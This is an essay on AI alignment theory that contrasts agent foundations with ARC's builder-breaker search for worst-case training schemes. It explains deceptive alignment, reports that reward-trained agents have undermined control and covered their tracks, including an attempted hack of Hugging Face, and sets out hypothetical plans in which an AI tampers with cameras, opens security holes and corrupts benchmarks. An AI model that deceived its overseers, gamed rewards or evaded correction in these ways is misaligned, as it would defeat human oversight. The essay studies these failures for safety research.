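# Worst-Case Theory of Machine Learning as an Alternative to Agent Foundations

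## Two kinds of alignment theory and the terms they use

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Most alignment researchers work by experiment, training models, testing them, and adjusting the training when the tests go badly. A much smaller group works on theory, hoping to know in advance which ways of building an advanced system are safe. These theorists disagree about where such a theory has to start.

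Agent foundations research seeks definitions and theorems about the beliefs, goals, decisions and self-modification of ideal or embedded agents (an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about). Its researchers think we can't align a system without first defining the concepts involved. The systems that worry people most pursue goals, but there is no agreed account of what makes a physical system an agent, or of what it means for an agent to have one goal rather than another. The researchers therefore see the first job as deconfusion, which means replacing a muddled concept, such as agency or optimization, with one clear enough to reason with. According to the wiki entry *Deconfusion*, researchers in this field tend to believe that robust practical solutions will need deeper deconfusion before anyone can make them concrete. By the same account, they have strong intuitions that certain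 formal objects should be definable, but they cannot yet define them.

The other camp, centered on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, starts from a developer's need for a training procedure that does not produce a treacherous model. It's an open question whether finding one requires a definition of agency, and ARC leaves the term undefined. ARC aims at worst-case alignment, a training scheme that works for every plausible way a network might turn out, not only the likely ones. Its researchers discard most candidate schemes on paper by finding a plausible story in which each one fails.

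### What training does and what testing leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x when its weights are θ. To train it, a developer chooses a loss L(θ), a single number that is high when the outputs on the training examples are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers this number. A computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

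θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. Then it repeats this a great many times. Developers of language models first use a loss that measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. Later they turn to reinforcement learning, in which a person or an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Training produces the algorithm that the network runs, without anyone writing it. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training inputs. Two networks that work quite differently inside can give the same outputs on all of those inputs and so have the same loss, however each would behave on other inputs. Which of them a training run produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and details of the procedure, and developers have little control over the result.

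Testing is of limited help, partly because confirming a very low failure rate takes too many tests. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source that the model will face in use, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls below 5% only when pn exceeds about 3. So the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, three million clean tests rule out a rate above one in a million, but a system with that failure rate and a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. If the failures are catastrophes, the standard has to be far stricter. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting physicist uses a target of 10^-30 per input as an illustration, for a model that billions of people might use for years. Nobody could run enough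 tests to establish that. Each output also has to be judged, which for a very capable model might take a committee of other AI systems.

The calculation also assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. In practice they differ, and a model may be able to distinguish them. Paul Christiano, who founded and runs ARC, gives the example of a model that answers truthfully only when it classifies its input as training data. Such a model could be perfectly accurate on the training examples, and adding more examples of the same kind would not fix the problem.

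### Deceptive alignment

That example is close to the failure both camps fear most, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training but would act against its overseers if it saw an opportunity. Suppose training has produced a model that has a long-term aim its developers did not intend and that can recognize when it is in training. Its developers would retrain or withdraw it if it behaved badly, so it behaves well in order to be deployed with its aim intact. Its outputs in training then match those of an aligned model, so the loss is equally low and gradient descent has no error to correct.

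Worse, Christiano (2026) argues in *Returning to ARC* that training might actively favor the change. An AI system that wanted its developers to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If a smart enough system drifted toward such a goal, its scores would improve, and further training might make it more capable without changing the goal.

A related failure doesn't require a long-term aim. Developers penalize bad behavior when they catch it, and a model can respond by behaving well or by getting better at not being caught. If it escapes control in order to cheat, retraining it gives the next version a reason to keep developers from noticing. The evidence for this second failure is stronger than for the first. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that public evidence from recent incidents makes it more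 than a theoretical possibility that agents trained to maximize reward will undermine human control and cover their tracks. Elsewhere, he gives the example of a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. But these incidents are weak evidence for deceptive alignment in the strict sense. Christiano describes current systems as fixed on their short-term task and likely to seize control only if doing so helped with that task.

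### The alignment tax

A developer can make any model safe by never running it, so alignment researchers rule out such solutions by limiting cost. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one, and a scheme is competitive if this tax is small. If an unaligned system costs $100 million to train and run, and an equally capable aligned one costs $105 million, the tax is 5%, and a cautious developer might well pay it. If the aligned system cost $1 billion, most developers would not pay, and those who did would lose ground to competitors who did not.

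Christiano gave his reason for insisting on this in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. If handing work to AI systems is far more efficient than any alternative, people who are uneasy about those systems have no good way to opt out, and coordinating to stop may be very hard. On this view, a safe system that costs ten times as much changes little, because people will keep using the unsafe one.

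Christiano now judges existing methods by the same standard. When he writes that they might "break down", he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He gives a 20–30% chance that this happens before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but developers will still fail because they implement them poorly. He counts this as one of the main arguments against spending effort on a project like ARC.

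ARC starts from gradient descent and looks for a way to modify it, so it can at least ask how much less competitive the modification would make the resulting system. If a theory of agents led to an AI system designed from scratch, that system would have to match the abilities of trained networks to be competitive, which would be hard.

### The two organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003, gave agent foundations its name and first agenda. Soares and Fallenstein set out that agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) argued for deconfusion. MIRI (2024) later announced that its agent foundations researchers, including Scott Garrabrant, were leaving to continue their work independently, while MIRI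 itself was pressing policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development.

ARC is younger. Its founder, Christiano, earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley and then led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. There he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. He left in January 2021 and founded ARC, at first as its only member. Christiano says in *AMA* (2021) that he left mainly to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions.

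For a time, ARC also housed ARC Evals, which tested what AI models could do. The group announced in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and renamed itself METR that December. It has since evaluated leading models before their release and probed the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. People still sometimes attribute METR's work to ARC, but none of it is part of the theoretical program described here.

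Christiano then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, chiefly for abilities that bear on national security. The mathematician Jacob Hilton became executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the website of the research training program MATS. In 2026 Christiano returned as executive director and Hilton became vice president of research. The five full-time researchers on ARC's staff list are Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer.

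Christiano runs ARC and also helps oversee OpenAI, one of the developers that ARC hopes will use its methods. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, still introduced him as the head of ARC on November 16. He also remains an adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, where he recuses himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

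The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it is working to produce formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. Its nearer aim is to understand their outputs better than random sampling allows. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer describes the hoped-for steps, speaking for himself rather than for ARC. Researchers would watch a network during training and record structure as it forms in the weights. They would use that structure to estimate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure, without having to observe one in testing. Then they would train the network to lower the estimate.

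Christiano describes ARC's approach as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail, and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' labor obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there's a significant chance the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusual for research this theoretical.

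### Which concepts have to be clear

The disagreement is easier to judge when narrowed to which concepts must be clear before a developer can trust a training scheme. For agent foundations, these include *agent* and *goal*, while for worst-case theory they include *knowledge*, *explanation* and *probability of catastrophe*. To use the worst-case concepts, a developer would need to find out what a network knows but does not report, define what counts as an explanation of its behavior, and estimate how often it would do something disastrous.

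Agent foundations researchers can point out that the usual definitions depend on terms from the first list. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano defined intent alignment as an AI system trying to do what you want it to do. "Trying" is a word about agents, and ARC puts it in quotation marks on its own home page. The definition of deceptive alignment also uses such words, since it describes a model that acts against people when it sees an opportunity. If nobody can say what these words mean when applied to a trillion weights, it is unclear how anyone could check that a scheme had ruled out deceptive alignment.

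ARC avoids this problem by not using these terms. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires a network, a description of the inputs it will receive, and a rule for which outcomes count as catastrophic, but not an account of the network's goals. A deceptively aligned model and a merely defective one would both receive high estimates, provided the estimates are accurate.

Someone still has to supply the rule that scores outcomes, so this moves some of the difficulty elsewhere, and it isn't obvious how much. Winer lists "something to align to" among the ingredients that ARC needs, and considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. In the version he finds most plausible, an AI system would defer on hard questions to the user's own later judgment. The system would then have to improve the world according to that judgment without influencing the user into approving, and Winer regards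 distinguishing the two as a real technical problem. The theory may therefore need a precise account of the users' goals, even if it doesn't need one of the network's goals.

If a theory of agency must come first, everything else has to wait for it. Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, efforts to slow AI development will probably delay it by months or years rather than decades. Having so little time doesn't show that the agency-first view is false, since a step can be necessary even when there is no time for it, but it makes it more harmful to be wrong about which steps are necessary.

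The strict claim that deconfusion about agency must come first would look false if someone produced a competitive training scheme whose safety case never relied on a definition of agent or goal, and determined critics could find no plausible way for it to fail. A theory of agents might still be useful for other purposes. If schemes kept failing at the point where their designers had to say what the network was trying to do, that would be good evidence for the claim. ARC could also fail for reasons unrelated to agency, for instance because explanations of large networks turn out to be too hard to find, and that kind of failure would not support agent foundations.

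## What a theory of ideal agents is meant to deliver

If agent foundations researchers found the definitions and theorems they are looking for, a developer could check whether a real system meets a definition and, if so, rely on the theorem. Much of the work begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its observations and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Using these weights, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

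No computer could run AIXI, and the model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what changes when the agent is part of that world. Such an agent is smaller than its world and made of the same stuff. It can reason about and modify itself, and it has no clear boundary where inputs enter and outputs leave. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state AIXI's alleged failures in this setting precisely and prove that they occur, working mainly with a variant of the model.

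### Problems for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

The difficulty in decision theory is defining what would happen if the agent did something it will not do. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, is designed to get as much money as possible, and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5. P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true. So we can prove that if P is provable, it is true,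 and by Löb's theorem it follows that P is provable. A program that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The example matters because a natural definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise" fails in a trivial case, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Nobody expects real AI systems to choose by searching for proofs like this.

Embedded world-models are a problem because an agent smaller than its world can't store a complete description of it. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but the usual guarantees require the truth to be in the collection. Robust delegation is about an agent that builds a more capable successor, as people would if they built advanced AI. The successor would have to learn its maker's goals and accept correction even when it had a reason to resist.

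Subsystem alignment is the closest of the four to machine learning. A search through a rich space of programs may turn up one that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, and that program could be deceptively aligned. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show how hard this is to rule out by testing. A program should only ever print 1, and printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. Of all the programs of length L that eventually print a 0, one waits the longest. To be certain from its output alone that an arbitrary program of that length will never print a 0, you would have to watch it for at least that long, and this waiting time grows faster than any computable function of L.

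This is a strong result about certainty, and a developer might settle for less. It also assumes that the observer sees only outputs. Demski and Garrabrant note that the problem would be easy if we could examine and understand the code, so the argument is a reason to look inside the system, which ARC also wants to do.

### Wentworth's case that the concepts are needed

*Embedded Agency* presents these problems as puzzles worth solving and does not argue in detail that safe AI depends on solving them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth does argue this in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts with a deliberately naive scheme in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. The AI might learn to produce outcomes that merely look good to people, or it might learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not in other situations.

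Both failures are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops being a good one once someone optimizes for it. In Wentworth's example, Soviet planners reward a nail factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny useless ones, then reward it for total weight and get lumps of steel. A powerful AI would optimize much harder than a factory manager, so small errors in the proxy would matter much more.

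Wentworth thinks that some definitions, which he calls "True Names", are exact enough to survive this pressure. Suppose an engineer tries to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and designs it so that the leak has zero correlation with the signals. An eavesdropper might still learn something from the leak. If a signal S is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the leak is S², the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that S was 0. If the engineer instead ensures that the leak has zero mutual information with the signals, which means that the two are statistically independent, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signals from it. Wentworth argues that if we had equally good definitions of "optimizer" and "goal", we could inspect a trained system for an inner optimizer with the wrong goal.

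People sometimes succeed without such definitions. Wentworth acknowledges that markets solved the nail problem, and that one-time pads, a kind of cipher, looked obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, and that a misaligned AI would look fine at first.

I find the case for robust definitions much stronger than the case that they must be definitions of agency.

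The engineer in the radio example needs an exact definition of leakage but no theory of eavesdroppers, and the guarantee holds against every eavesdropper. The inspection also assumes that trained networks contain optimizers and goals that fit the definitions, and that someone could find them in the weights. Nobody has shown this, and the definitions do not exist yet.

### Logical induction

MIRI's researchers finished one substantial piece of the program, an account of uncertainty about mathematical facts. Someone who doubts that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can settle the question by calculating, without new evidence. Standard probability theory can't represent this doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so anyone certain of the sum must be just as certain of the digit.

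*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. By day n, a theorem prover has produced a finite list D_n of proved sentences, and the reasoner publishes its prices for that day. A trader is a sequence of rules T_1, T_2, ..., one per day, for buying and selling shares. Each rule must depend continuously on the prices so far, and a trader is efficient if a computer can work out the rule for day n in time polynomial in n.

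To value a trader's holdings on day n, take any assignment W of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with D_n. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with D_n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and its possible winnings grow forever. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, for example, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof had appeared, make 50 cents a day without further risk. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

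The main theorem is that, for any such theorem prover, a computable sequence of prices meets this criterion. In the proof, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders, give them budgets, and combine them into one trader, with smaller weights for those further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because the trading rules are continuous. Without continuity, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above.

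Any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from eventually shows up in the prices. If a program can quickly generate a list of theorems, the reasoner learns to give the nth theorem a probability near 1 by day n, even if its proof would take far longer to find. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the probability that a distant digit is a 7 approaches 10%. The probabilities also become fully consistent in the limit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the framework the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature".

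Logical inductors are not practical and were not meant to be. The algorithm is extremely slow, and no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of a given theorem. It also cannot focus on the sentences that matter for a decision. Finally, it is not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow from a false statement, and the program choosing between $5 and $10 needed such answers.

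To apply the theorem to a trained network, we would have to show that no efficient trader can exploit the network's probabilities, or that they approximate prices with this property. Nobody has shown either. We can't find out by measurement, because measurements cover only finitely many days, and changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested using gradient descent to find approximately stable prices for a small set of simple traders, but didn't test the idea.

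ARC has its own reasons to study this kind of uncertainty. A network's weights and a description of its inputs determine how often it fails, so someone who has both but doesn't know the failure rate is uncertain about the result of a calculation. Christiano wrote a technical report on the subject for MIRI in 2014. ARC now wants usable estimates for particular networks with limited computation, and a guarantee about the infinite limit does not provide them.

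### Guarantees for agents that learn

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy works closer to machine learning, on theorems about agents that learn from experience. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out to build a general theory of intelligent agents in which one could prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Developers would still have to check that the proof's assumptions held in the real system, much as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Kosoy thinks such a proof would still be much better than a chain of informal steps, any of which might hide a mistake. Kosoy also proposes a design, Physicalist Superimitation, for an AI that would learn its user's values and act on them.

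Theorems in this area usually bound an agent's regret, which is how much less reward it collects than it could have if it had known the truth from the start. The usual bounds assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, an assumption that fails for embedded agents. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis describes the world only in part and so allows a set of probability distributions. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result within that set.

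Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, apply this to a repeated choice between options. In each round the learner picks an option x, an adversary picks any distribution P that the true hypothesis h* allows for x, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from P and receives a reward r. The best result that the learner could guarantee per round if it knew h* is

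V* = max over x of (min over P in h*(x) of the expected reward),

and its regret after T rounds is

R_T = T·V* − E[r_1 + … + r_T].

When rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome, Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps total regret over T rounds to roughly √T, so average regret per round falls like 1/√T. They also prove that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, which means they almost certainly have no efficient algorithm. They call their result a small step toward what alignment needs.

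Working implementations are at an even earlier stage. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than the classical agents they compared it with. It also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars.

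By "worst case", Kosoy's theorems mean the worst environment an agent might face, whereas ARC is concerned with the worst network that training might produce. For the theorems to apply to a network trained by gradient descent, the network would have to learn as reliably as the algorithms in the proofs, in an environment that satisfied the proofs' assumptions. Nobody has established that this happens. A developer could instead use one of the algorithms from the proofs, but the current ones handle only very simple problems, so they would not be competitive.

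Another gap is that regret bounds normally require that the agent can recover from its mistakes, since it has to try things to learn. This matters for safety because an AI catastrophe would be an irreversible mistake. Kosoy calls such mistakes "traps" and lists them among the unsolved problems.

### Translating between two models of the world

Wentworth and David Lorell work on ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to human concepts. ARC has looked for training schemes that would work even if the AI's concepts were very unlike ours. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when a translation between the AI's concepts and ours must exist.

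Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but nobody observes directly. Call Alice's Λ_A and Bob's Λ_B. The theorem assumes that

- both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ (agreement on observables);
- X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_A in Alice's model, and independent given Λ_B in Bob's (mediation).

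Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if X₁ alone determines Λ_A and X₂ alone does too. Wentworth and Lorell call this extra condition redundancy, and call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. Their standard example is temperature. You can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

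The proof is short in the exact case. Fix a value of Λ_B. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but we can calculate Λ_A from either of them. If two independent quantities are always equal, both must be constant, so the value of Λ_B determines Λ_A. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make must cover these, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ_A.

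The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within ε_med bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within ε_red bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty left about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times again. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, so that result satisfies redundancy to within about 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority result.

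To apply the theorem to a trained network, we let a person take Alice's place and the network take Bob's. The person's concept must be a natural latent over some pair of observables, and many pairs have no useful natural latent. The network's internal variables must account for the whole relationship between the two observables. The network and the person must also make the same predictions about the observables. This agreement is least likely where the network knows more than the person, which is also where people most need a translation. Wentworth and Lorell cite encouraging evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations, but they do not test these conditions on a trained network.

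Even if the conditions held, the theorem would guarantee only that a translation exists, however hard it is to find or compute. Bob's latent can be a copy of the raw data, in which case the theorem shows only that the human concept is a function of the data. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents had basically solved how to handle approximation, and that the next task was to bridge theory and practice. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes the intended route to a real system, in which researchers would clear up their confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to interpret an AI's internal concepts, choose a good target among them, and redirect the AI's search toward it. The last step requires the AI to contain a search process that someone could redirect, which is another premise about trained networks that the theorem doesn't establish.

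### Replies to the charge of irrelevance

Critics may reasonably ask what a $5 bill or a market in theorems has to do with a language model. Demski and Garrabrant reply that they are mostly not trying to connect each problem to a particular AI failure, and don't expect a future system to cause harm by being "bad at counterfactuals". They worry that developers will build powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts, and they doubt that ordinary work on making AI more capable will correct those concepts. They compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, argues that the field fits neither mathematics, whose theorems need not describe anything real, nor science, which starts from an observed phenomenon.

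This is a fair defense of doing the research, but it gives a developer little reason to wait for the results. Demski and Garrabrant point out in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without any of this understanding. Gradient descent could likewise produce capable agents before anyone has a theory of them.

Kosoy offers a more direct argument, which applies to any aspect of intelligent agency that we don't understand. An AI that lacks this aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned systems. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and we are likely to miss it if we fail to account for something. The argument's weak point is the assumption that we will probably fail to align a system if we don't understand some aspect of it. That assumption would fail if developers could check a whole network for catastrophic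 behavior without first understanding each aspect of its agency, and ARC is trying to find out whether they can. In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the learning-theoretic agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time.

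## Proposing training schemes and breaking them on paper

ARC's researchers search for safe training schemes with the builder-breaker method, alternating between proposing a scheme and describing a plausible case in which it fails. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) explained how he uses this method to look for schemes that rule out egregious misalignment, his term for an AI system strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it. Deceptive alignment is one form of this. Most techniques that might prevent egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as what kinds of models neural networks learn and how those models change with scale, so Christiano looks for schemes that work even in the worst case.

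He accepts that there may be no scheme that meets this standard. But the work might still go faster, because it is often easier to think of one story in which a scheme fails than to work out how it would behave in practice. And since a worst-case scheme has to work in simple cases too, researchers can try it on toy examples they can reason through by hand.

### The procedure

Christiano's description comes down to roughly these steps:

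1. Start with an unaligned benchmark, a training algorithm that would produce a capable system but includes nothing to make it safe.
2. Propose an algorithm that is meant to be safe and still competitive with the benchmark.
3. Tell a story in which the proposed algorithm leads to egregious misalignment or turns out to be uncompetitive.
4. Add details to the story until it contradicts itself or some known fact, or until it seems clear that the remaining details could be filled in.
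5. If the story survives, change the algorithm, or add an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out.

If Christiano can't find a failure story, he specifies the algorithm in more detail to make one easier to find. If every algorithm he can think of has failed, he checks again whether each failure story is consistent.

Researchers should be careful about adding assumptions. Christiano's own example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. A commenter on his post suggested a different kind of assumption, that a model will very rarely mispredict what would happen if it disabled its own safety mechanisms. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about how training turns out, and researchers could rescue any scheme if they were free to add assumptions like that.

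Christiano would count two outcomes as success. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, which developers should then implement to see how it works. The other is a clear hard case, meaning a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable and which explains why so many algorithms fail.

In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, an estimate he said came largely from intuition. He had felt close to hopeless about the problem ten years earlier and had made progress since. He also thought that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one, though he admitted that this problem is stated far less precisely than most. His 2026 estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals is not directly comparable, because it refers to a particular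 approach and has a deadline.

Even in the better outcome, Christiano expected at most some convincing arguments and a few years in which people looked for a failure story without finding one, not a proof of safety. He also expected the practical work that followed to be much larger than the theoretical work. For instance, researchers might show in theory that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more than an unaligned one, but they would still have to measure whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much, which matters a great deal.

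### Human feedback and hacked cameras

The simplest of Christiano's three examples is an AI system that observes the world through cameras and controls motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The system then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

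In the failure story, the predictive model represents the world more accurately than people do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model captures but no human viewer would notice. The system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a fiction more attractive than any future it could really bring about. Because the search looks for the best-rated video, it finds such a plan.

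Christiano then made the story more specific. Perhaps the plan changes configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Perhaps the developers wanted a design for a new computing cluster, and the plan corrupts the benchmarks they use to measure its performance. He thought something like this was fairly likely to happen eventually but far from certain. It was enough for his purposes that he could find no contradiction in the story.

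The story also bears on whether alignment theory needs a definition of agency. Christiano derives a dangerous outcome from a predictor, a search over plans and some human raters, without saying what a goal is. He does assume that the system searches over plans, but the search is part of the algorithm he describes, so he doesn't have to find it in the weights.

### Iterated amplification and inaccessible information

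An obvious fix is to help the raters. In iterated amplification, AI assistants help people judge a plan, for instance by pointing out consequences the people missed. Developers then use the improved judgments to train better assistants. AI debate and several related proposals also break a hard judgment into pieces that are easier to check.

Christiano's failure story for this whole family involves knowledge whose justification can't be divided into smaller pieces. Suppose the system learns a model of the physical world by gradient descent on a huge number of videos. The model predicts the camera images and also events off-screen, such as what code is running on some computer. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can replace them. The reason to believe them is that this model fitted the data better than its rivals, but establishing that took a search far larger than any computation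 the trained system can do when answering a question. The search also produced too many intermediate results to store in the weights. The developers therefore can't split the work of justifying the model among assistants.

They can either refuse to use the model, which makes their system uncompetitive, or use it and face the hacked-camera problem again, because the plan might involve computers off-screen and the assistants have no way to report what those computers are doing. Christiano was less sure of this break than of the previous one. He wrote in the comments that it was not "super obvious" that amplification couldn't work, and that nobody had written up very clean arguments against it.

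### Imitative generalization and low-level models

Christiano's next proposal, imitative generalization, changes what the developers search for. Instead of looking for any model that predicts the videos, they look for a description of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and can use to predict the videos themselves. In a simple version, they choose the description z that maximizes

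log₂ P(z) + log₂ P(data | z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the description, and P(data | z) is the probability that they would give the data if they believed it. People who understood such a description could presumably also use it to tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

Now suppose that the best description is in terms of atoms. It includes the atoms of the computer that stores the videos, so every pixel is easy to read off it. Suppose too that it takes another 1,000 bits to state how arrangements of atoms correspond to people, cameras and burglars. Adding these bits to z lowers the first term by 1,000 and doesn't raise the second, because the atoms already determine the pixels. The search therefore leaves them out. People end up with a description that predicts the video perfectly but that they can't use to tell whether the camera is showing the truth.

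One commenter asked why they wouldn't notice this and have the system search again. They might, but the scoring rule would still favor the same description. If they rejected it without a replacement, they would lose its predictions and be uncompetitive.

On closer inspection, Christiano found the story inconsistent. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, a limit embedded agents also face. So imitative generalization briefly seemed safe from this break.

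But Christiano could repair the story. A real system would have to reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, and its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien. The extra statement translating them into human terms would again add bits without improving predictions. Christiano concluded that this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm. ARC later studied the problem in the repaired story under the name eliciting latent knowledge.

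### What counts as a break

These stories are strange, and the method depends on somebody deciding which ones to take seriously. Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. By "plausible" he means that all its details can be filled in consistently with everything he knows.

Christiano agrees that no neural network would really learn to simulate atoms or deduce theorems from a list of axioms, but he expects powerful models to do things that resemble physical modeling or logical deduction as part of something messier. He hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated, so he doubts that a scheme that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. This presumption is reasonable, but it doesn't cover schemes that rely on statistical regularities found only in large trained networks.

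Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and author of the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the method but couldn't see what would stop him from breaking every scheme in the same way. Developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how those patterns will work in new circumstances. In Shah's all-purpose story, developers use algorithm A to train a model for some task but fail to consider a circumstance C. The model learns a rule that works everywhere except in C, and then C happens.

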